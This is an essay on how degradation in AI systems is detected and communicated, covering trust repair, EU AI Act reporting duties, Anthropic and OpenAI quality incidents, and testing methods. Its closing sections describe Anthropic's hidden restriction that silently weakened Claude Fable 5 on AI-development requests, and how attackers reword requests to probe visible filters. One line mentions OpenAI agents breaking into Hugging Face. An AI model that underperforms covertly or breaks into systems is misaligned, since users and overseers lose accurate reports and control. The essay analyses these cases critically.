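> **Rain cleared at 15:05. Accuracy should be normal from then on.** The system normally misses about 1 vehicle in 20. 34 "no vehicle" images from 14:10 to 15:05 still need a second look.

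The system should wait for perhaps ten minutes without rain before sending this, in case the rain has only paused between showers. The last line matters because a return to normal accuracy does not correct the results from the previous hour.

The all-clear repeats the normal miss rate because even a system that is working normally makes mistakes. At 98% accuracy, the system has a 64% chance of making at least one error in the next 50 images, and an operator who expects none may think the problem has returned. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI was performing within its expected range.

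Researchers call attempts to restore trust after a failure "trust repair". They have mostly studied robots, and have mostly measured trust by asking people how much they trust the robot. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes a study in which 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm without picking up a piece. Afterwards it either carried on without comment, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. When it named a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

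People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, whether in vague or specific terms, and especially when it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. Because the admission came with an apology and the specific explanation came with a repair, the experiment can't separate their effects. Ratings also fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it made three different ones, perhaps because people knew what to expect.

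A vague apology that raises trust can also do harm if the fault is still there. The targeting system's operator should trust it less while it rains, so an apology that raised her trust at 14:10 would undermine the warning. While performance is degraded, the message should help her rely on the system less where it is weak. Attempts to restore her trust should wait until performance has recovered.

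Studies disagree about which explanations restore the most trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment in which a robot regained the most trust by blaming external factors. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors* (2025) found that people regained slightly more trust when an AI doctor attributed the problem to itself (average ratings of 3.99 compared with 3.77), but the type of explanation accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Designers should give the actual cause of a drop in performance, such as rain, whatever its effect on trust. If the cause was a faulty update, the supplier should say so, even if it is embarrassing.

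Apologies alone seem weakest at restoring confidence in a system's competence, which is where they are most needed. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology after a failure largely restored people's opinion of its communication but only partly restored their opinion of its competence. The paper recommends adding corrective action. For a degraded AI system, that could mean rerunning the affected images and telling the operator which results have changed.

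Promises are even riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. When designers write an all-clear after a software repair, they should therefore avoid "This problem has been fixed" unless engineers have good evidence for it. "The new version found 95 of 100 test vehicles this morning; next check at 18:00" is a smaller claim that remains true if the fault comes back.

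## Who else needs to know: developers, managers, regulators and the public

An operator who sees a warning on screen usually can't repair the system, replace it or find out who else it has affected. According to the US Defense Department's testing guidance, developers, testers, commanders and executives need different information from the same instruments. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the department's digital and AI office (CDAO), includes regulators, taxpayers and international allies among the stakeholders who should have justified confidence in military AI.

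Developers, managers, regulators and the public need different information because they make different decisions. A developer repairing a model needs the cases it got wrong, which would be little use to an executive deciding whether to renew the contract. The times in the table are rules of thumb, except for the regulator's, which the law often sets.

| Who | Decision | What they need to know | How soon | Channel |
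|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to use this result | Which results to doubt and what to do instead | Before the next affected result | The screen she works on |
| Manager or commander | Whether to keep using the system, and who does the extra work | How many errors, since when, and what the fallback costs | The same shift | A call, then a written summary |
| Developer | What to repair | The failed cases with their right answers, the software version, recent changes of equipment | Within a day | A fault report with the data attached |
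| Tester | Whether the repair works | The conditions of the failure and what earlier tests left out | Before the repaired version goes out | The shared test record |
| Other organisations that use the system | Whether they have the same problem | The symptom and how to check for it | As soon as it could plausibly affect them | A notice from the developer |
| Executive | Whether to pay for a repair, a replacement or more staff | Harm, cost and legal exposure | Within a day if people may have come to harm | A briefing |
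| Regulator | Whether to order a correction or a recall | The harm or risk, how many sites, what the developer is doing | By the legal deadline | An official report |
| People affected | Whether to seek treatment, a second opinion or an appeal | Whether it concerns them and what to do | As soon as they can act on it | Direct contact, or a public notice if nobody can identify them |

### A triage model misses one group

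Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and a model ranks them by urgency. Twenty are urgent, and the model normally misses one. On 1 March the hospital starts using new finger-clip oxygen sensors that read slightly too high on dark skin. The model uses these readings, so it begins to miss 1 in 5 urgent cases among the tenth of patients with dark skin. That is about one extra missed patient every three days. The overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 6.5%, and nobody suspects the sensors.

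By 15 March, doctors have confirmed the diagnoses of the first 20 urgent patients in the group, four of whom the model missed. A model that had not degraded would miss four or more about 1.6% of the time. But if the hospital tracks ten groups of this size, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will have this many misses by chance, so the hospital has reason to suspect degradation but no proof.

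The triage nurse should be told first, before she sees her next patient. She doesn't need the statistics to act on the warning, so the message could read: "Urgency scores may be too low for patients with dark skin. Ask a second nurse to assess any of them the model ranks as not urgent." Reassessing every patient ranked as not urgent would avoid sorting patients by skin colour, but it would take about 180 second assessments a day instead of 18.

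The clinical lead does need them, along with the start date, because she has to choose between extra checks and switching the model off, and find staff for either. She also has to deal with the 270 or so patients in the group whom the model has ranked as not urgent since 1 March. If the model really misses 1 in 5 urgent cases, about six of these patients were urgent, and doctors have found only four.

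The vendor needs the readings, scores and confirmed diagnoses for these patients, the model version, and a list of everything the hospital has changed recently. The list matters most here because it shows that the sensors changed. The regulator needs to know who has been harmed, how many other hospitals might have the problem, and what the vendor is doing about it.

Patients need to know whether the problem affects them. The hospital should phone any patient whose condition the model may have missed to explain this, list the symptoms to watch for and offer another examination. A miss rate would be of very little use to them. If a patient was harmed, the hospital also owes them a fuller explanation once it knows the cause.

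The hospital should send each group a separate message, because a single message with all of this in it would bury the nurse's instruction and show patients' records to people with no right to see them. A message short enough for the nurse would give the vendor nothing to investigate. Waiting for a version fit for the regulator would be worse, because the nurse would keep trusting low scores in the meantime. The messages must agree on the facts, so the hospital should write them all from one incident record and send everyone a correction when that record changes.

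### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses, such as triage of emergency patients, and AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the "provider" (the vendor in the example) and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer" (the hospital).

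Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires the vendor's instructions to describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. This would give the hospital a baseline for the group in the example. Article 14 requires the vendor to enable the people who oversee the system to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. It does not require the system to alert users when it has got worse, so a vendor could argue that a page of charts is enough, even if a nurse has no time to read them.

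Once the system is in use, Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor it as the instructions describe. If the hospital has "reason to consider" that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. Four misses in 20 would arguably be reason enough. But the article doesn't mention extra checks as an alternative to suspension, so a hospital that depends on its triage model may be slow to admit that it has such a reason.

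The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. But if staff discover a slow decline only after eight months, the hospital may already have deleted the logs that would show when it began and which patients it affected.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly so that it can correct problems in good time (Recital 155). The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently over their life cycle. A vendor that has reason to think its system no longer meets the requirements must correct it and inform deployers. These duties are best suited to a gradual loss of accuracy because they apply even if no one has been harmed.

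Reporting a serious incident does depend on harm. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 gives the vendor at most 15 days to report after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. A model that falls from 95% to 85% accuracy without causing any of these harms triggers none of these deadlines.

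The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on applying the article. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient, and gives an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system as an example. Vendors would then still have the duty even if a doctor made the final decision. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), notes that a hospital must tell the vendor about a serious incident "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the hospital can't reach the vendor, it must notify the authority itself, according to a guide from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA.

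It can still be hard to tell which incidents must be reported. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), a key problem is applying the threshold for "serious" consistently. The difficulty extends beyond medicine. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

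### Most of these duties have not started

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on instructions, oversight and deployers' monitoring now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage model could fall into both categories, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

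The articles on performance data and serious incidents have applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first of the postponed rules applies.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption favours models that nobody updates, which are the most exposed to drift. If retraining counts as a significant change, a vendor that retrains a degraded model will lose the exemption and take on all the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

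### Medical-device law and the US framework

If the triage model is a medical device, stricter rules apply. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 counts any deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so manufacturers may have to report a near miss. They must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents if it could substantially change the balance of benefit and risk, and must specify in advance how they will detect such a rise and over what period. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring reports of degradation itself, but it works only if someone recognises each missed patient as an incident.

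To avoid duplication, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. In the example, the vendor would report the missed patients under the device regulation. If the misses amount to unlawful discrimination by skin colour, the vendor would also have to make a separate report under the AI Act. That report might go to a different authority, leaving each authority with only part of the information. The authority receiving the AI Act report would inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

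| Duty | Who | Trigger | Is actual harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system in use | Hospital | Using it | No |
| Collect and analyse performance data | Vendor | Supplying it | No |
| Correct the system and inform deployers | Vendor | Reason to think it no longer meets the Act's requirements | No |
| Suspend use, tell the vendor and the authority | Hospital | Reason to think it may endanger health, safety or rights | No |
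| Report a serious incident under the AI Act | Vendor, or the hospital if it can't reach the vendor | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes, or a breach of rights |
| Report a serious incident with a medical device | Vendor | An incident that caused, or might have caused, death or serious harm | No |
| Report a trend in lesser device incidents | Vendor | A statistically significant rise that threatens the balance of benefit and risk | No |

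The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It recommends that organisations communicate incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and document how they track, respond to and recover from them. This is broader than Article 73 because it includes errors that hurt no one. But the framework sets no deadline or threshold, and NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore it.

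### Why the news stalls between organisations

A vendor can see its model's inputs, scores and software versions, but it seldom learns what happened to the patients. The hospital has that information but can't inspect the model or compare itself with other hospitals. The EU AI Act only partly solves this problem. Article 72 refers to data that deployers, such as hospitals, "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform vendors "where relevant".

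Closing it could save a great deal of time. Suppose the vendor treats 12 or more misses in 80 urgent cases as confirmation. A healthy model would reach that total less than once in 1,000 tries, while one that misses 1 in 5 would reach it about 90% of the time. With two urgent cases a day in the affected group, one hospital needs 40 days to collect 80. Ten hospitals with the same sensors need four days if they pool their results. If they don't, they will miss about 120 extra patients between them before each has its own 80 cases, compared with about 12 if they do. (Both figures leave out the wait for diagnoses.)

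Privacy law complicates the pooling. To find out that the model fails people with dark skin, the hospital needs data on skin colour or ethnic origin, which EU law protects. The 2026 regulation lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias when strictly necessary, but only if no other party gets access to it. A hospital that relies on this permission can't send the vendor each patient's ethnicity, but it could send totals, such as "4 misses in 20 urgent cases", if they don't identify anyone. This permission doesn't require hospitals to check their results by ethnic group.

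The organisations also have reasons to keep quiet. A vendor that announces a suspected fault creates evidence that it knew, and a rival may use the announcement to win its customers. If vendor A checks its model every week and reports four problems in a year, while vendor B checks once and reports none, a careless buyer will choose B. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem, because if they admit that a model got worse, people may ask why they kept using it.

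*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), based on a review for MITRE of about 50 frameworks and reports, lists 66 needs that an AI system should meet, including "Reduce Liability" and "Supports Redress & Feedback". Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the goals of assurance can conflict, and these two clearly can when a fault is suspected. A lawyer who wants to reduce liability may advise silence, but a patient can't seek redress for a mistake she hasn't been told about.

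A buyer can change these incentives through the contract, which can require the vendor to report within a day any fall in performance beyond an agreed tolerance, promise the vendor outcome data in return, and state that neither side will treat a prompt report as an admission of fault. The last clause binds only the buyer and the vendor, so an injured patient could still sue. Buyers should also ask vendors how often they check for problems, because a count of reported problems means little without that information.

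Medical device reporting in the United States depends heavily on users telling manufacturers about malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting malfunctions that injured nobody is voluntary. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if its recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, but they can do so only if they hear about it.

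### Telling people before the cause is known

Disclosing a problem before anyone has confirmed it risks a false alarm, but the errors continue while the vendor waits for a diagnosis.

Suppose the vendor has 40 hospitals as customers, ten of them have the new sensors, and finding the cause will take four weeks. If the fault is real, those ten hospitals will miss about 84 extra patients in that time. A provisional notice could ask all 40 to give second assessments to patients in the group with low scores. At five minutes each, with 18 a day at each hospital, these would take about 1,700 hours of nurses' time over the four weeks. If the suspicion is 50% likely to be right and second assessments catch every missed patient, nurses would spend an average of 40 hours for each one found. If the suspicion is only 10% likely to be right, the average rises to 200 hours, and a short-staffed hospital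 could reasonably object that those hours would do more good elsewhere.

The 40-hour case seems to me worth it for conditions that can kill within a day. In both cases, it is better to send the notice and pool the results at once, because a few days of shared data could show whether the decline is real long before anyone finds the cause. Hospitals would then be doing extra assessments for days rather than weeks.

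An early notice can follow the pattern of an operator's warning, as long as it describes the problem as unconfirmed and includes a promise of an update. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows this kind of staged disclosure by letting a vendor submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. The vendor must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It would be wise to save a copy of the degraded model before repairing it.

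Evidence that justifies telling one person may not yet justify telling another, because a false warning does more harm to some people than to others. A false warning takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a letter to all 270 patients could frighten people whom the model ranked correctly and fill the department with worried visitors. Staff could instead review the 270 records, which would take about 22 hours at five minutes each, and telephone the patients whose records look doubtful. This can't wait until the hospital finds out which sensor was at fault, because some of the patients may have untreated pneumonia.

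### Reports from users

Information also has to flow from users to the people responsible for the system. A nurse may notice that the model keeps underestimating how ill breathless patients are weeks before a monthly audit detects it. NIST's framework calls for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal results.

A nurse in a busy department won't fill in a two-page form. The quickest way for her to report a problem is to press a button next to the score that saves the inputs, the score, the model version and the time, then add one line on what seems wrong. Copies should go to the hospital's own safety team as well as to the vendor, because the vendor has a motive to explain reports away and can't see the new sensors. Someone should then tell the nurse what came of her report. If she never gets an answer, she will probably stop reporting problems.

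Staff should treat single reports as weak evidence. At the 9% rate of mistaken reports in Tan and colleagues' experiment, 50 nurses who each handle 100 cases would send four or five reports about a model that had not degraded. Five reports about the same kind of patient are much stronger evidence of degradation than five unrelated ones, so the safety team should sort reports by patient group, equipment and software version. A cluster is a reason to confirm more diagnoses in that group, as a drift alarm would be.

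A lack of reports is only weak evidence that an AI system is working well, since people can't report errors they don't notice. If the model ranks a patient as not urgent and she goes home, the triage nurse may never learn that she came back by ambulance two days later. The hospital has to track these cases itself, for example by reporting every return within three days to the team that checks the model's scores.

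Patients are in the weakest position to report. Article 26 will require hospitals to tell them that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but not that the system has recently got worse. The Act lets anyone complain to the authority about a suspected breach, and the device regulation requires governments to encourage patients to report suspected serious incidents. A patient who waited four hours with a dangerously low oxygen level could use either route, but only if she knew that a model had put her at the back of the queue.

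## Language models that get worse or are made weaker

People who use a language-model service seldom know what has changed behind it. The provider runs the model on its own servers and can alter the model, or the software around it, at any time. When users suspect a change, they call the service "degraded", a word that covers three different events.

| Event | What the user sees | What the user can do |
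|---|---|---|
| Errors and outages | Requests fail or time out | Try again later or use another service |
| Unintended loss of quality | Normal-looking answers, more of them wrong | Check more answers, including recent ones |
| Deliberate substitution or restriction | A notice, or only a normal-looking answer from a weaker system | Decide whether the weaker answer will do |

### One phrase on the status page

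Providers report incidents on public status pages. On 27 November 2026, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported elevated errors on requests to the company's newest model, and six minutes later the company reported that it had deployed a fix. Nineteen days earlier, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) had used the same wording for elevated errors on the previous version. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates on Codex* (2025) also carries the label "Degraded performance".

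People whose requests failed that morning already knew it. The title is more likely to mislead someone whose requests went through but returned bad code. She may think the notice explains the bad code and, when the fix arrives, conclude that the answers are good again, although the company had reported nothing about their quality. It is just as easy to assume the answers are good because the status page shows no incident. Such a page is evidence that requests are getting through, but very weak evidence that the answers are as good as last week's.

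A status page can also tell users that a model's answers have got worse. Anthropic's notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed the affected models and the dates when the problems began and ended, so users could work out which results to recheck. But Anthropic had already fixed both of the bugs it described by the time it posted those details on 9 September 2025.

### Three changes to Claude Code

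Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models read, edit and run a programmer's files. In March and April 2026, many of its users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent. On 23 April, Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models. The changes did not affect requests that other companies' programs send directly to the models through the API.

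| Change | Began | Ended | What users heard at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | A message in the program explained the new default |
| Earlier reasoning lost after a break | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing about the fault |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Nothing about the loss of quality |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. At the "high" setting, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally took so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits. After complaints, the company added notices at startup and a visible selector, but most users stayed on medium. They may have preferred the speed, or they may have ignored the selector as the drone volunteers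 ignored their gauge. The company later restored the higher default.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is accurate if "model" means the trained network, which hadn't changed. But the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, and a programmer who got one from Claude Code on 5 March would not have cared much whether the network itself had changed. So this first change belongs partly with the deliberate restrictions, although the company announced it and let users undo it.

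The second change had a bug. Providers store the processed text of a conversation in a cache so that the language model doesn't have to process it all again at every turn, which saves time and money. If a user goes away for an hour, the cache expires, and the system has to process everything again when the next message arrives. According to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, that one message could use up a significant share of the usage allowance for someone with 900,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the conversation (InfoQ, 2026). Engineers therefore meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made the previous edits. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why users' allowances were used up faster.

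The third change added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Claude was to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the limit for several weeks without seeing performance fall. When it later removed instructions one by one and ran a broader set of tests, it found that the limit had lowered performance on one test by 3%.

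### Why the company's checks missed them

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from ordinary complaints, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and staff who used the program daily. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, whereas a typical test starts a new session and runs it to the end. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions on the company's own machines. Once engineers began looking for the cause, they took more than a week to confirm it.

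A suitable test would start a task, leave the session idle for 61 minutes, resume it, and ask several turns later why the model had made its first edit. That is easy to describe in hindsight, but somebody has to think of including the hour's break beforehand, as somebody at Mount Sinai had to think of separating the stormy days.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have, that it would run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and that it would gradually release changes that might make the model less intelligent. It also promised to give its code-review tool access to more of the surrounding code, because Claude Opus 4.7 had found the caching bug with that access and Opus 4.6 had not. None of these promises requires the company to tell users about a suspected decline while it is still investigating.

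### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic had similar problems seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that overlapped between August and mid-September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, and could exclude the most probable next word from consideration.

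The routing bug shows why a provider can miss what a customer finds obvious. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a misrouted request succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80% (Anthropic did not publish the size of the loss), the overall success rate would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point. By the formula for labelled cases, the company would have needed about 97,000 test tasks to detect that drop. But the routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there, and her success rate would have halved while a colleague on the right server saw no change. Fewer than ten tasks could have been enough to make her suspicious.

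On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the bug much worse, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic saw complaints rise on 29 August but did not connect them with the traffic change. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

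After that episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers. Continuous testing should catch a routing error, but it would not necessarily have caught any of the three changes in 2026, which were in Claude Code rather than the servers. Two of the promises in the later post, to have staff use the public version and to test each prompt change, address that gap. Both times, Anthropic fully explained the faults to users only after repairing them, so users could recheck old work but could not take extra care while the faults lasted.

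### A harder case at OpenAI

Complaints don't always lead to a clear cause. Users made similar complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that it had found no single large fault. The team attributed the complaints to a mixture of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

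In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, traced a further regression to a security measure that ran each time the program started. By his timeline, the first affected version came out on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the release. He could trace the fault because the code was public, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have traced a routing error on Anthropic's servers in the same way.

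The regression means that "we looked and found nothing large" is a provisional answer, even from a team with access to everything. It doesn't prove that most of the complaints about Codex were justified, since one fault in the program may have affected few of the people who complained.

### How an outsider can test a model

Outsiders can also use fixed test questions, with the same instructions and settings each time. They need earlier results to compare with, so they have to start before they suspect a decline.

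The set of tasks also has to be large. A tester who knows the old success rate precisely needs about 1,140 tasks to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. Reusing the same tasks, as the hospital does with its nightly test cases, cuts this to about 480 if 5 tasks in every 100 go from success to failure and 2 go the other way. But a language model's output is partly random, so even an unchanged model will fail some tasks that it passed the day before. If 10 tasks in every 100 go from success to failure and 7 go the other way, the fall is still three points, but the tester needs about 1,170 tasks.

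Differences in test setup can shift a model's score by as much as the decline being measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, includes two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of programming tasks. An outside group measured 81% and Anthropic measured 83%, with the same surrounding software and effort setting. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes a larger gap on a scientific benchmark, where Fable 5 scored 21.4% on the public leaderboard and 24.7% in the company's own run. Anthropic considers this gap within the noise. Anyone who compared last month's score from one source with this month's from the other could see a change of two or three points in a model that had not changed.

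One remedy is to run a second model as a control, ideally one the tester has downloaded, so it can't change. If both models do worse on the same day, the test is probably the cause. For tasks with no single right answer, the tester can mix old answers with new ones, remove the dates, and ask people which they prefer.

Tests also need to use the product that people are complaining about. In spring 2026, a careful daily test through Anthropic's API would have found nothing, because the faults were in Claude Code. A test of Claude Code with the effort manually set to "high" would have missed the change of default, and a test that always started a new session would have missed the lost reasoning. A negative result therefore applies only to the product and settings that the tester used.

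### Why impressions mislead

Most users never run a test, and some will have a run of failures by chance. If 100,000 people each give an unchanged model 50 tasks, and it succeeds on 80% of them, the typical user sees 10 failures, but about 630 users will see 18 or more. If even half of those 630 write about it online, their posts will look like many independent reports that the model has gotten worse, while people who had unusually good results say nothing.

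In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a user describes a "honeymoon phase" after each new release, followed by a slow decline. A provider could cause that pattern by cutting costs after the reviews are published. It could also occur with an unchanged model, because people may give a new model harder work after it does well on the first jobs, and a program that grows for three months becomes harder to edit. The user offered no measurements that could separate these explanations. Recovery is no easier to judge from memory. In another thread, *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user later reported that the model was now catching errors but could not tell whether anyone had fixed anything.

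Still, such reports are worth taking seriously. Users were right in August 2025 and again in March 2026, both times before Anthropic's own tests showed a problem. The company credits people who sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It shares its trained network with Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners because of what it could do in hacking and biology. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and keep Fable 5 from answering them.

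Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Requests in these areas would go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would be told every time. The company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The system card contained a fourth area that the announcement left out. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. Under that paragraph, if a request was aimed at building the most advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, Fable 5 would answer less effectively, with no sign to the user, instead of falling back to another model.

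Anthropic named three ways it could make a model weaker. It could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. Or it could fine-tune the model, training a small part of it further so that it performs differently. The company estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of its traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

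The share could have been much higher than average for the organisations concerned. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, a weakened model would have answered up to 30% of theirs. The real share was probably lower, since companies that build AI are likely to be heavy users. Nobody outside Anthropic could find out whether they belonged to that group.

Researchers and developers objected within hours to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Goldman (2026) collected their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, was appalled at losing access in an underhand way. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes his view that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned", and raises the concern that academics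 could no longer trust their own measurements of the model. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction, arguing that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power.

The next day, Anthropic agreed to disclose the restriction but kept it in place. It would now send flagged requests about building advanced models to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did with other flagged requests. This answers Lambert's complaint but not Howard's. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the restriction even with notices.

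### The case for silence

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company originally chose an invisible safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. The company said that an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and so catch fewer innocent requests, and that it had wanted to release the model quickly.

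The critics gave too little weight to the point about innocent requests. If attackers can find out exactly what a filter blocks, the provider has to block requests that are well short of dangerous, including some harmless questions. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. The visible filters were already catching harmless questions. In Fable 5's first days, Understanding AI's reporter asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model.

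If no notice reveals when a hidden safeguard is active, an attacker has to infer it from the model's performance. Suppose the safeguard lowers the success rate on some kind of task from 80% to 60%. An attacker who knows the normal rate would have to try each wording on about 29 tasks to see which rate applies. That is a real obstacle, especially if each task takes hours to run and grade, but a rival laboratory with money and staff could still afford it.

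### The case for disclosure

An ordinary user would find it much harder to detect a weakened model this way. A doctoral student debugging one training program doesn't have 29 similar tasks and a known success rate for each. If Fable 5 returns a poor solution, she may conclude that her idea doesn't work. If a notice told her the model had been weakened, she could ask another model or a colleague, or do the job herself. Without a notice, a determined opponent can still detect the weakening by spending some time and money, but an innocent user has no evidence of it.

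It also makes users doubt answers to many requests it doesn't affect. Anyone working near the forbidden area has reason to wonder about every disappointing answer, because the 99.97% of traffic that the safeguard leaves alone looks the same to them as the rest. The provider has thus miscalibrated its users' trust and made a sound product less valuable. The paragraph in the system card helped users no more than the banner reading "Performance may vary".

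Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to correct, because users can't report a false alarm they can't see. With the visible filters, complaints and expert advice led to large corrections. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and that a rewritten classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filters in each Claude Code session. For the hidden safeguard, users had only the company's word that there would be "very few false positives".

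On balance, the case for disclosure looks stronger, at least where people build on the answers. It would be weaker for requests that only someone planning an attack could plausibly make, but a provider can refuse those outright, which also tells the user that she won't get help. A delayed notice is a possible compromise. If Anthropic had told customers each Monday that it had restricted some of the previous week's requests, attackers would have learned much less than from an instant reply, and the student could still have gone back to her rejected idea. However, she would have lost up to a week, and an attacker with many accounts could have tested a different wording on each.

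### What the notices cover now

Under the revised system card, the request goes to an Opus model in Anthropic's own applications, and the user is told which model handled it. A program that calls Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with a reason by default. If its developer has switched on automatic fallback, a different model answers, and the response includes a record of the change.

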